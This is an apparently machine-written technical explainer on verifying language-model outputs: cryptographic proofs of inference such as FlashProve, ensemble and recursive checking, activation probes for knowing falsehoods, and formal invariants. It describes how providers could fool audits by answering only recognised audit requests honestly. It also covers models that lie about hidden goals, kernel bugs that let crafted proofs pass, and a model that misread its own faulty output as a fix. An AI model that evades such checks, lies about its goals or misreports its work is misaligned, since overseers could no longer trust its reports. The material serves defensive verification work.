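# Verifying the fidelity of language model outputs: cryptographic attestation, ensemble checking, recursive verification and probe-based audit

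## What it means to verify a language model's output

Verifying a language model's output means establishing that the text came from the model and settings the provider promised, and that its content meets the recipient's requirements. Verification is needed because most people use large models remotely, sending a prompt over the internet to a provider that runs the model and returns a reply. Solberg (2026) writes in *Sable* that the customer cannot tell from the reply alone which model wrote it, whether the provider compressed the model more than advertised or cut the answer short, or whether the random choices behind the wording followed the agreed procedure. The verifier, which decides whether the output passes a check, may be a person, a program or another model.

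### How a model turns a prompt into text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The layers combine them with the model's weights, which are billions of numbers fixed by training. The intermediate results are called activations. After the last layer, the model produces one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

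The program then converts the scores, called logits, into probabilities. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard rule, in which the probability of a token with logit z is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. T is the temperature, and lowering it shifts probability towards the tokens with the highest logits. If there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. The program draws one token from these probabilities, using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

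A language model often gives different replies even when the weights, prompt, settings and seed are the same. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on details such as how many requests the machine is processing together. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tiny numerical difference can change one token, after which the rest of the reply may be completely different. Two honest runs can therefore disagree, so a verifier cannot treat every mismatch as a sign of fraud.

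### Computation fidelity and content fidelity

An output has computation fidelity when it is what the named model would have produced with the agreed prompt and settings. Because sampling is random, this usually means that the reply comes from the right probability distribution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines an honest provider as one whose distribution over replies equals that of the advertised model for every prompt. An output has content fidelity when what it says meets the stated requirements, or invariants, whichever model produced it.

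Computation fidelity and a correct answer can each occur without the other. Suppose a clerk pays for a large model and asks it to total three invoice lines of 1,240, 385 and 92. If the provider runs the promised model exactly as agreed and it answers 1,707, computation fidelity holds but the answer is wrong. If the provider secretly sends the request to a cheaper model that answers 1,717, the answer is correct but computation fidelity fails, because the clerk did not get the model named in the contract.

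Genuine models often fail in the first way. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put medical examination questions to Google's Gemini-2.5-flash through the official service. It answered 83.82% correctly, so about one answer in six was wrong even though no other model had been substituted. Patodiya (2026) reports a starker case in *Broken on Arrival*, which tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models on one's own machine. Most of the files were quantized, meaning that they store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Seven hardly worked at all. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and each rebuilt file matched the published one exactly. None of the five could solve any of 164 programming tasks, so even a perfect proof that one of them had produced an output would not show that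 the model worked.

Evidence of an output's origin does not show that the output is true, and the designers of these methods tend to acknowledge this. Guan's *AEX* (2026) proposes signed statements that tie a reply to its request, and lists factual correctness among the things they do not prove. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a "semantic gap" between cryptographic proofs and what people want to know.

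The identity of the model can matter as well as the content of its reply, because many requirements are hard to check from the text. A patient, for example, cannot easily tell sound medical advice from plausible advice. The best evidence available may then be that the reply came from a model with a good test record. In research, the identity of the model is part of the claim. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that had used "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. If such a service runs a different model, a paper's results don't support its statements about the named model, however sensible the replies were.

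### Where failures come from

The most ordinary source is unintended model error, where the provider runs the right model correctly but the model's answer is wrong, as with the clerk's 1,707.

Careless serving is the second source, and it can happen even at a provider with strong reasons to avoid it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer prompts, affecting 0.8% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another gave high probability to tokens that did not fit the context, so an English reply might contain Thai characters. The third sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the decline that users were reporting.

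Quality can also fall while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from early 2026 to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep replies short. Whether such changes break computation fidelity depends on what the parties agreed. If they never specified the reasoning level or the standing instructions, changing them doesn't breach the agreement. The problem grows when many companies host the same openly published weights. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the developer of the Kimi models, attributes a significant share of odd test scores to wrong sampling settings and reports widespread differences between outside hosts and the official service.

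A cheating provider does something similar on purpose. Large models are expensive to run, and Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could bill for a model with 405 billion parameters while serving one with 70 billion, or a quantized copy of the larger one. To make this harder to detect, it could mix genuine and substitute replies, or send only the well-known test questions it recognises to the real model. Guo and colleagues add that a service charging for reasoning it hides from the customer can overbill by overstating how much was done, which leaves no trace in the reply.

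The rate of cheating is hard to estimate. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 24 shadow endpoints they tested failed an identity check. Neither figure is a rate of cheating, because a mismatch does not establish the operator's intent, as Zhang and colleagues say. Cai and colleagues note that a provider may reroute requests simply because a server is overloaded.

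The last source is a model that misreports what it represents as true. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a "knowing falsehood" as a statement that the model believes to be false. Because it is unclear what belief means for a machine, the paper accepts any of three kinds of evidence for it. The conversation may contain clear proof of the fact, such as the result of a search the model has just run. The model may give a different answer once the experimenter removes a pressure or incentive to mislead. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact.

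This failure differs from honest error even when the words are identical. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so its denial is a lie, while the other model's is honest. A reader could not tell them apart from the sentence alone. Proof that each provider ran the promised model would not help either, since both may have done so.

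### Four methods of checking

Cryptographic attestation verifies the computation that produced an output. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that makes any later change to the model's weights detectable. It may then supply a proof of inference, a cryptographic proof that the output follows from those weights and the given prompt. Such proofs now exist for models with 32 billion parameters and, in Anthropic's FlashProve, about 400 billion. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement proved, so the provider can keep its weights secret. The alternative is hardware attestation, in which a key inside a chip signs a statement about the software and data the chip has loaded. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service and found that none offered customers either kind of evidence with model replies.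 A verifier who has the weights can also re-run the model and compare the results.

Ensemble checking compares the answers of several models, or several runs of one, and accepts or rejects the output accordingly. Its value depends on the models or runs making different mistakes. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can repair software and prove the repair correct, three judges each voted on five properties of a formal specification, the precise statement of what the repaired program should do. All three accepted four of the properties and rejected the fifth, faithfulness. One judge explained that the specification had merged two different errors into one and left out the text that the program returns. A proof checker did not catch these problems, because the proof was valid for the specification as written.

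In recursive verification, a model checks an output, a second check examines that verdict, and so on. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, build the chain from a response, a critique of it, and a critique of the critique. The hope is that each step is easier than the one before. A reader who cannot review a long mathematical proof may still be able to judge a specific objection to one of its lines. To test whether the hope holds, Wen and colleagues compare the chain with a majority vote that takes about the same effort, since extra work of any kind might improve the result.

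Probe-based audit uses an activation probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is a knowing falsehood, from the model's internal activations. The simplest version, the linear probe, takes the activations at one layer and one token, multiplies each by a learned coefficient, adds the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers train the probe on transcripts they have labelled. The verifier needs the activations, so the method requires either openly available weights or the provider's cooperation.

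In this field, "probe" and "recursive" each have two meanings. *CertClaim* (2026), a method for checking which model a coding service uses, uses "probe" to mean a question that an auditor sends to the service from outside, while Hollinsworth and colleagues use it to mean a classifier that works on the model's internal activations. Calling the first a "test query" and the second an "activation probe" avoids confusion. Wen and colleagues use "recursive" to mean checks of checks, but the word also has a cryptographic meaning. Solberg's recursive proof would prove that the verifying program accepted another proof. Its purpose is to replace a bulky piece of evidence with a short one, and it does not check the output a second time.

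### Measuring a check

The catch rate of a check is the share of bad outputs it rejects. Its false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs it wrongly rejects. Most checks produce a score, and the verifier chooses the threshold above which to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates, so a catch rate means very little without its false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an activation probe for detecting falsified statements by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs containing a falsification. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1%, it caught 18.9%.

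When bad outputs are rare, most of a check's alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad, and a check catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. It rejects 90 bad outputs and 198 good ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false.

Cryptographic proofs have a different measure, the soundness error, which is the highest probability that a false statement passes the check. Solberg calculates 2^-103 for Sable, about one in 10^31, under an idealised model of its hash function. The soundness error covers every adversary that the proof's assumptions allow, whereas a catch rate is an average over the bad outputs that testers collected, and a cleverer adversary may do better than those examples. However, the soundness error concerns only the encoded statement. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) treats showing that the encoding captures the intended model as a separate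 obligation.

Checking every output may cost too much, and a verifier can often manage with spot checks. If a fraction p of outputs is bad, one randomly chosen output is good with probability 1 - p, and n of them are all good with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance of finding at least one bad output is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^n.

If a provider substitutes a cheaper model on 1% of requests, 299 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. The same chance requires 29 checks at a substitution rate of 10% and 2,995 at 0.1%. As Guo and colleagues emphasise, the number of checks needed does not depend on how many requests the service handles, so the overhead of auditing a very large service can be negligible.

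The formula applies only when the verifier selects outputs at random. A provider that recognises audit requests and answers only those honestly will pass any number of them. The verifier also has to sample across all the traffic and the whole period in question. Anthropic's misrouting in 2025 was "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, while many others noticed nothing. 299 clean replies to one customer would therefore have been weak evidence about the replies other customers received.

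The formula also assumes that the check never misses. If the check catches a bad output only with probability q, then p in the formula becomes p times q. Guo and colleagues give the example of a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a check that catches 1% of the bad replies. A 95% chance of detection then takes about 3,000 audits, compared with 29 for a perfect check. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured q for a small model quantized from 16 bits to 4. With one test query, q was 0.42, so detecting substitution on a tenth of requests would take about 72 queries. With another, q was 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 0.05, which made that query useless for detecting substitution.

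A check with a 2% false-alarm rate, applied 299 times to an honest provider, will raise about six alarms on average. The verifier therefore has to determine whether there were more alarms than an honest provider would cause, which requires a larger sample or a second, more exact check on the outputs that failed. Even if a perfect check gives 299 clean results, the verifier can conclude only that substitution on 1% or more of requests is unlikely. Any reply that nobody checked may still be a bad one.

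## Writing requirements as invariants that can be checked

A request such as "summarise this claim accurately" is hard to check because two careful readers may disagree about whether a summary is accurate. An invariant replaces the request with a condition that every output either meets or fails. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) defines the condition as a function φ(x, y) of the input x and the output y, which equals 1 if the output complies and 0 if it does not. The function must be decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes and returns its value.

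Anyone who writes such a function has to settle questions the request left open. If the request says "the amounts must be right", the writer must decide whether this means the amounts the customer claimed or those the insurer agreed to pay, and whether leaving one out is an error. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between an informal request and the precise behaviour of a program. The remedies Lahiri describes range from a few tests that rule out likely misreadings to a full specification of what the program must do.

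### An insurer's four invariants

Suppose an insurer pays an outside host to write 10,000 claim summaries a day with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. At about 4,096 tokens per request, the host processes about 41 million tokens a day. The insurer sets four invariants.

| Invariant | Condition | What can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The summary came from the named weights, prompt and settings | Evidence about the computation |
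| B | The summary parses and its amounts add up | An ordinary program |
| C | The claim file supports every statement | A comparison with the file |
| D | The model does not assert what it internally represents as false | The model's activations |

Invariant A, computation fidelity, needs more detail before a verifier can use it. "The named weights" should mean a commitment to one exact set of weights, since a quantized copy may carry the same model name. The settings include the temperature, sampling rule and number format. Because two honest runs can round differently, the insurer must also state how much numerical disagreement it will accept.

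A sentence can satisfy C and violate D, or the reverse. If the model misreads a repair bill and reports the wrong garage, C fails, but D holds because the model does not represent its claim as false. If the file contains a forged bill, and the model represents it as forged while calling it genuine, the file supports the sentence, so only D fails. D also needs an agreed definition of "internally represents as false", such as one based on the three kinds of evidence that Hollinsworth and colleagues accept for a knowing falsehood.

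### What can decide an invariant

A program can check B. The insurer requires each summary to arrive in a fixed format, with a list of payments and a total. The program rejects a summary with a missing field, adds the payments in whole cents and compares the result with the total. It can also check that the policy number matches the file and that every cited document exists. These checks take so little computation that the insurer can run them on all 10,000 summaries. However, a cited document may exist without supporting the sentence that cites it.

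Numbers in prose are harder to check because the program has to identify what each one refers to. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) has the model tag each number with a pointer to a record in a structured data set. A program compares the number with the record under a stated rounding rule and marks the number as verified if they match. In the paper's example, the record gives economic growth of 5.7%. A tagged "6" passes if the rule allows rounding to a whole number, while an untagged "5.7" stays unmarked even though it is correct. An insurer would probably allow no rounding for payments.

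Other invariants compare several outputs. The insurer might require the model to report the same settlement figure when a claims handler rewords the request. The verifier should choose the rewordings and define which differences count as violations before running the check, because otherwise it is too easy to excuse a mismatch.

Measuring whether two texts mean the same thing can be unreliable. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) tested embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare texts, on 209 short questions. For each question, a model wrote 25 rewordings that kept the meaning and 15 edits that changed it. A good embedding should place every edit that changes the meaning farther from the original than any faithful rewording. The better of two embedding models did so for only 30% of the questions. Adding "not" can reverse a question's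 meaning with one word, while a faithful paraphrase may change most of the words. On long paragraphs the success rate was 98–100%. For a settlement figure, it is safer to extract the number from each reply and compare the numbers, although a model that misreads the same line every time will still pass.

C needs a reference text, which here is the claim file. In Koomullil's procedure, one model splits an answer into separate claims, and another scores how strongly the source supports or contradicts each claim. A program labels each claim as supported, contradicted, contested (both) or unknown (neither). It releases the answer only if the supported share of the content, weighted by importance, is high enough and the contradicted or contested share is low enough.

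Contradiction needs its own score because support for the rest of an answer can hide it. Koomullil gives the example of a recommendation stating that a patient's kidney function of 22 is within a drug's permitted range, when the label requires at least 25. If the other claims are sound, a system that counts only support could report 95% and release the recommendation.

Koomullil tested the procedure on 264 answers altered to contradict their sources and 203 unaltered ones. With a threshold that releases an answer when only half its weighted content is supported, it caught all 264 altered answers and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the unaltered ones. But C requires support for every statement, which corresponds to a threshold of 100%. At that threshold, the procedure blocked 25.6% of the unaltered answers. If the rate were the same for claim files, the insurer would have to review about 2,560 good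 summaries a day.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how the scoring model reads the file. When it scored each passage separately, the rate at the lower threshold rose from 6.4% to 35.0%, because no single passage supported a claim that combined facts from two. Claim files contain many documents, so the insurer would face the same problem. A simpler rule that blocked only contradictions did almost as well in the test, with a catch rate of 97.7% and a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. But all the altered answers contained contradictions, so the test gives little information about invented details that are simply absent from the source. C also forbids those details, and the simpler rule would not block them.

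Some requirements, such as that a summary be fair to the claimant, can only be checked by judgement, not with a program or reference text. The insurer can still turn part of such a requirement into something easier to check, such as "the summary mentions every reason the claimant gave for filing late". A person or a panel of model judges has to assess the rest, and the insurer needs to measure how often those judgements are wrong.

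### Certificates that a small program can check

A short program is enough for B, but some rules, such as a tax code or the exclusions in an insurance policy, have hundreds of branches. A program that checks them becomes long and may contain mistakes. A formal proof lets the verifier rely on a much smaller program. Lean, one system built for this, is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The part of Lean that checks the proofs is called the kernel.

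The insurer first writes the invariant as a formal statement. The model then proposes an output and a proof that the output satisfies the statement. The kernel checks whether every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step does not. For example, Lean can prove by calculation that the clerk's three invoice lines add up to 1,717. If the model proposes 1,707, no valid proof exists, and a correct kernel will reject any proof the model sends. The check is therefore just as strong when the model is unreliable or even dishonest.

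The verifier must also check what the proof assumes. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, then treats the gap as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Lean's reference manual recommends listing the axioms behind a theorem and looking for any beyond the three standard ones. Koomullil makes this part of the definition of a valid certificate, which must pass the kernel and may depend only on the standard axioms and on assumptions it declares by name.

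A dishonest proof might also establish an easier statement that looks like the intended one. Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator when the stakes are high. The verifier writes the intended statement in a trusted environment. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the statement it proves matches the intended one. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

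Koomullil applies these certificates to the calculations around a language model, not to the model itself. For C, the certificate proves that, given the scores, a released answer kept its contradicted and contested content below the limit. Its declared assumptions include that the scores are correct and that the first model split the answer faithfully, without dropping a claim that would have failed. No mathematical proof can remove these assumptions, so Koomullil recommends testing the scoring model every month, and again whenever someone replaces it or changes the source documents. An auditor can re-check a certificate without the model's weights or prompt, in less than a second by Koomullil's estimate.

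Avni and colleagues add a record of who checked what, and when. In their scheme, called proof-carrying output, a named authority publishes the function φ. The AI system returns an answer with a proof written for Rocq, another proof assistant, and the recipient runs an independent validator. Before acting on the answer, the recipient records a commitment to the query, specification, output, proof, validator version and time on an append-only ledger. This prevents anyone from replacing the output later or backdating the check. The recipient reveals the proof only if an auditor asks for it.

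One of Avni and colleagues' three working examples is a tax computation. The inputs are multiple-choice selections and signed documents, and the proof must show that these inputs lead to the stated result under the published rules. The method does not cover free prose, the authenticity of the inputs or the correctness of the specification. The insurer could therefore use it for a settlement calculation, but not for the narrative part of a summary. A proof based on a forged repair bill would still pass.

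Someone still has to write the tax rules in a formal language. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models translate US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, with one function for each cell of a form. Their system ran the program on completed returns and rewrote any function that gave a wrong value. On 51 returns held out for the final test, the program written with GPT-6 got every cell right. When GPT-6 worked out the returns directly, with access to web search, it completed only 66% correctly.

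The test returns exercised only about 73% of the program's branches, so the perfect score does not establish that the program follows the tax rules in every case. Han and colleagues also compared 50 cells written by another model, Claude Opus 5.5, with a reference implementation. They proved that 43 matched the reference for every possible input, and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of the differences were the model's mistakes. In the seventh, the reference was wrong, giving some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000. If the model had made the same mistake, the proof of equivalence would still have succeeded.

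The kernel can be wrong too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture about whole numbers. According to a post-mortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the supposed disproof exploited a fault in Lean's kernel. The release notes for the repaired version of Lean (2026) say that a malicious program could make the kernel accept any theorem, even through comparator. An independent kernel called nanoda did not have this fault, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the Lean fault and a separate fault in nanoda.

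In September, Lean's developers closed three more ways to get a false proof accepted, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. Nanoda had also accepted one of these proofs. All three required deliberately constructed input, so they matter most to someone who, like the insurer, would receive proofs from an outside host. Lean's *Comparator* can now run nanoda alongside the official kernel. Using both, and keeping both up to date, makes a false proof harder to construct, but the two kernels do not always fail independently, since both accepted one of the same false proofs.

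### Specifications that miss the intention

A proof can be valid and still leave out what people wanted. Koomullil tested certificates for an AI agent working with files, where each action had to satisfy written conditions, such as "the user owns this file", before it could run. The certificates, whose proofs used no axioms, blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. Koomullil notes that such a certificate does not guarantee that "the property is the right one", and the remaining third of the unsafe actions got through because the written conditions did not cover them.

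*SWE-Proof* measures how well a model can write the right property. It takes 500 real fault reports from open-source Python projects and supplies a formal specification of the correct repair for each. Claude Opus 4.8 had to repair the code, and hidden tests judged the result. Working unaided, it passed the tests on 85.0% of the faults. When it also had to write its own specification and prove that its repair met it, the rate barely changed, ranging from 83.8% to 85.6% across three proof systems. When it was given the correct specification, the rate rose to between 94.0% and 96.2%. Some of this gain came from learning which part of the code to change, but that information alone raised the rate only to 88.2%. The model could usually produce the proof but had more trouble deciding what to prove.

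The tests also missed some faulty repairs. When auditors searched for inputs on which the unaided repairs behaved differently from the correct ones, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. Specifications in structured English did not solve this problem. With one such specification, the model passed the tests on 97.8% of the faults, but only 80.0% of its repairs also passed the audit. With formal specifications, also requiring a proof lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point on average.

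In a separate experiment, the model wrote only the specification, and three model judges audited it. On average, 56% of the specifications passed. The most common failure, in 42.5% of cases, was a lack of faithfulness, meaning that the specification covered only part of the required behaviour. In 13.1% of cases, the specification was wrong about the behaviour it did cover.

A fault in Django, a framework for building websites, shows how this happens. A visitor could crash a date form by entering the year 1234567821345678. The existing code handled ordinary invalid dates by returning text such as "2017-0-23". The correct repair returns "0-0-0" for an oversized number, which the form then rejects with an error message. The model instead sent oversized numbers to the existing handler, which returned "1234567821345678-1-1". The model's specification recorded only whether the program had accepted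 the date or used the fallback, not the text returned. The proof succeeded at the first attempt, but the repair failed the hidden tests. When the model tested the repair itself, it printed the wrong text and took it as a sign that the crash was gone.

The specification described earlier, which three judges rejected as unfaithful, came from another run on the same fault. The judges could settle the other four properties partly by running code, for example by confirming that the proof system accepted a correct repair and rejected the original faulty program. Running code could not show whether the specification should cover the returned text, because that depended on what the form was for. The judges had also seen the correct repair and the names of the hidden tests, which an insurer reviewing its own invariants will rarely have.

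The problem was fairly common. In one run, 498 of 500 submissions passed the proof check, but 69 of those failed the hidden tests.

Invariant B has the same weakness. A summary that lists no payments and gives a total of zero adds up correctly. So does one that leaves out a payment of $385 and lowers the total to match. *SWE-Proof* tests its specifications in several ways that the insurer can borrow. The original faulty program must fail the specification, slightly altered versions of a correct program should fail it too, and auditors try to write an incorrect program that passes. The insurer can take a correct summary, remove a payment or swap two amounts, and see whether B still accepts it.

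These trials lead to a stricter version of B, which requires every payment in the claim file to appear exactly once, with the right recipient and amount, and the total to equal the sum of the payments. The insurer should then look for good summaries that the new version rejects. A good summary might leave out a payment that the insurer made and later reversed. Whether a reversed payment belongs in the summary depends on what the claims handlers need, so someone has to ask them. The insurer can save each example with the agreed verdict and rerun them all whenever anyone edits the invariant.

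## Proving which model produced an output

The insurer's invariant A requires every summary to come from the named weights, prompt and settings. Solberg writes this kind of claim as y = F(W, x, r), where F is the exact procedure that produces the reply y from the committed weights W, the prompt x and a random seed r that the provider did not choose. The insurer could confirm the claim by repeating the calculation, but that requires hardware that can run the model and access to the weights, which many providers keep secret. A proof of inference lets the insurer confirm the claim on an ordinary processor without the weights.

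To make such a proof, the provider commits to the model's weights. It writes the forward pass, the calculation that takes the tokens through all the layers, as equations between whole numbers. It then commits to the intermediate values and answers random questions about them. The insurer checks the answers against the commitments.

### Commitments and equations

The commitment depends on a hash function, which turns any data into a short value so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value. The provider splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, which is the root of a structure called a Merkle tree. Changing a single weight changes the root. The provider can later reveal one block by sending it with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree below the root. For 1,024 blocks, that is ten hashes.

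The equations need whole numbers because rounding in ordinary model arithmetic varies from run to run. Proof systems also work modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. In Sable, Solberg's system, p is 2,130,706,433.

Working with remainders could let a dishonest provider pass off a false equation as true. For example, 12 and 5 are equal modulo 7, so the provider could claim that 3 × 4 = 5. Sable prevents this by also proving that the values stay within ranges too small for either side of an equation to reach the modulus p.

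The provider next records the intermediate values and commits to them as well. Solberg counts about 600 billion of these values for a sequence of 16,384 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

### Freivalds' check

Matrix multiplication makes up much of a forward pass. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication.

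A provider claims that the product of A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row, is C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The last entry should be 50. The verifier picks a vector r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r.

With r = (1, 1), Br = (11, 15) and A(Br) = (41, 93). But Cr = (41, 94), so the claimed product C is wrong. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the check misses the error, because the column that contains it is multiplied by zero.

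For any vector (r₁, r₂), the two results differ by exactly r₂ in the second entry, so the check misses the error only when r₂ = 0. If the verifier draws r₂ at random from the p remainders that Sable uses, the chance of that is less than one in two billion. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes only 3n². At n = 5,000, that is 125 billion multiplications compared with 75 million.

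The provider has to fix C before it learns r. If it knew in advance that the verifier would use (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column. For the same reason, in a proof of inference the provider commits to its intermediate values before it receives the random questions.

### Checking a sum without seeing its terms

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to read A and B, one of which contains the model's weights. Sumcheck, a protocol from the early 1990s, removes this requirement by letting the verifier check a long sum while seeing almost none of the terms.

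To check the same false product C, the verifier picks two random numbers, say u = 2 and v = 3. It weights the two rows of C by 1 - u and u, which are -1 and 2, and the two columns by 1 - v and v, which are -2 and 3. The weighted entries of C add up to 106. Applying the row weights to A gives the pair (5, 6), and applying the column weights to B gives (8, 10). If C were the true product, 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 would also be 106, but it is 100. The verifier can't see either pair, so the provider has to defend the claim that this sum is 106.

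The provider treats each pair as two points on a line. The line a(k) = 5 + k gives 5 at k = 0 and 6 at k = 1, while b(k) = 8 + 2k gives 8 and 10. The sum is therefore g(0) + g(1), where g(k) = a(k) × b(k) = 40 + 18k + 2k². An honest provider would send g. To support a claimed sum of 106, the provider must send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add to 106, such as h(k) = 40 + 24k + 2k².

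The verifier confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 106 and picks another random number, say k = 4. It asks for a(4) and b(4), which the provider must derive from the matrices it has committed to. These are 9 and 16, and their product is 144, but h(4) is 168, so the claim fails. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so a false claim survives this round with probability at most 2/p.

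Sums in a real model have thousands of terms. The sumcheck protocol numbers the terms in binary and replaces one binary digit with a random number in each round, which halves the number of terms left. A sum of 1,024 terms therefore takes ten rounds. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic's FlashProve runs about 2,000 sumchecks for a single inference.

The verifier must also know that a(4) and b(4) come from the committed matrices. The provider therefore adds redundancy to each matrix with an error-correcting code before hashing it. In the code that Sable uses, the encodings of two different sets of data differ in more than half of their positions. If the provider answers from altered data, it will disagree with its commitment in so many positions that checking a random sample of them is very likely to expose it.

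### Steps that are not multiplication

A model also has to calculate exponentials and other functions that are awkward to write as equations between whole numbers. The provider and verifier agree on a table for each of these functions that lists the correct output for every allowed input. The provider then proves that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

Suppose the table contains the entries 3, 5 and 8, and the calculation used 3, 3 and 5. The verifier picks a random number α. The sum over the numbers used is 1/(α - 3) + 1/(α - 3) + 1/(α - 5). The provider reports how often it used each table entry, which gives 2/(α - 3) + 1/(α - 5) + 0/(α - 8), and the two totals agree. If the provider had used 4, the first sum would contain 1/(α - 4), and no set of counts could make the totals agree except at a few values of α. Both totals are long sums, so sumcheck can verify them.

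Working with remainders creates a loophole here too. If a provider used the wrong value 4 exactly p times, the terms would add up to p/(α - 4), which is zero modulo p, and the error would go undetected. This could happen in practice because a 16,384-token sequence in Qwen2.5-32B requires about 700 billion lookups, far more than p. Solberg prevents this by dividing the lookups into groups smaller than p and counting each group separately.

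### Replacing the live challenger with a hash

In the procedure so far, the verifier sends random numbers while the provider waits. This is inconvenient, and the exchange convinces only that verifier, because an auditor who reads it later cannot rule out that the two sides agreed on the numbers beforehand.

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the live verifier with a hash function. The provider calculates each random number by hashing everything it has committed to and sent so far. The provider cannot learn a number before fixing its earlier answers, because changing an answer changes the hash. This produces a single file that anyone can check at any time by recalculating the hashes.

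However, a dishonest provider can now retry in private, changing a detail and hashing again until a favourable number comes up. A chance of one in two billion offers little protection against a computer that calculates billions of hashes. Sable therefore draws its sumcheck challenges from a set of about 2^124 values. Its overall soundness error is 2^-103, so a provider that tried 2^60 hashes would have a chance of about 2^-43, or one in nine trillion, of passing off a false statement. This calculation assumes that the hash function behaves like a source of true random numbers.

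### FlashProve

These techniques are old, but applying them to large language models used to be very slow. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026), zkLLM (2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove one inference of a 13-billion-parameter model, and zkGPT (2025) took about 25 seconds for the much smaller GPT-2. The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

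FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second for the same model on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect when a routing service substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker alters the reply. The proof is zero-knowledge, so a company can use it without revealing its model's weights.

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its weights, about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the work of proving grows with these active parameters, not with the total. FlashProve handles requests in batches after the model has answered, and a batch of 24 takes almost four minutes. A single request runs at only 17 tokens per second, so a full window of 1,024 tokens takes about a minute.

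Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. At 10,000 requests a day, it would last the insurer more than four years. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and a verifier can check it in 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one.

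Proving a reply still takes far more GPU time than generating it. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time per token as ordinary serving on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much when the ordinary server ran at its heaviest tested load.

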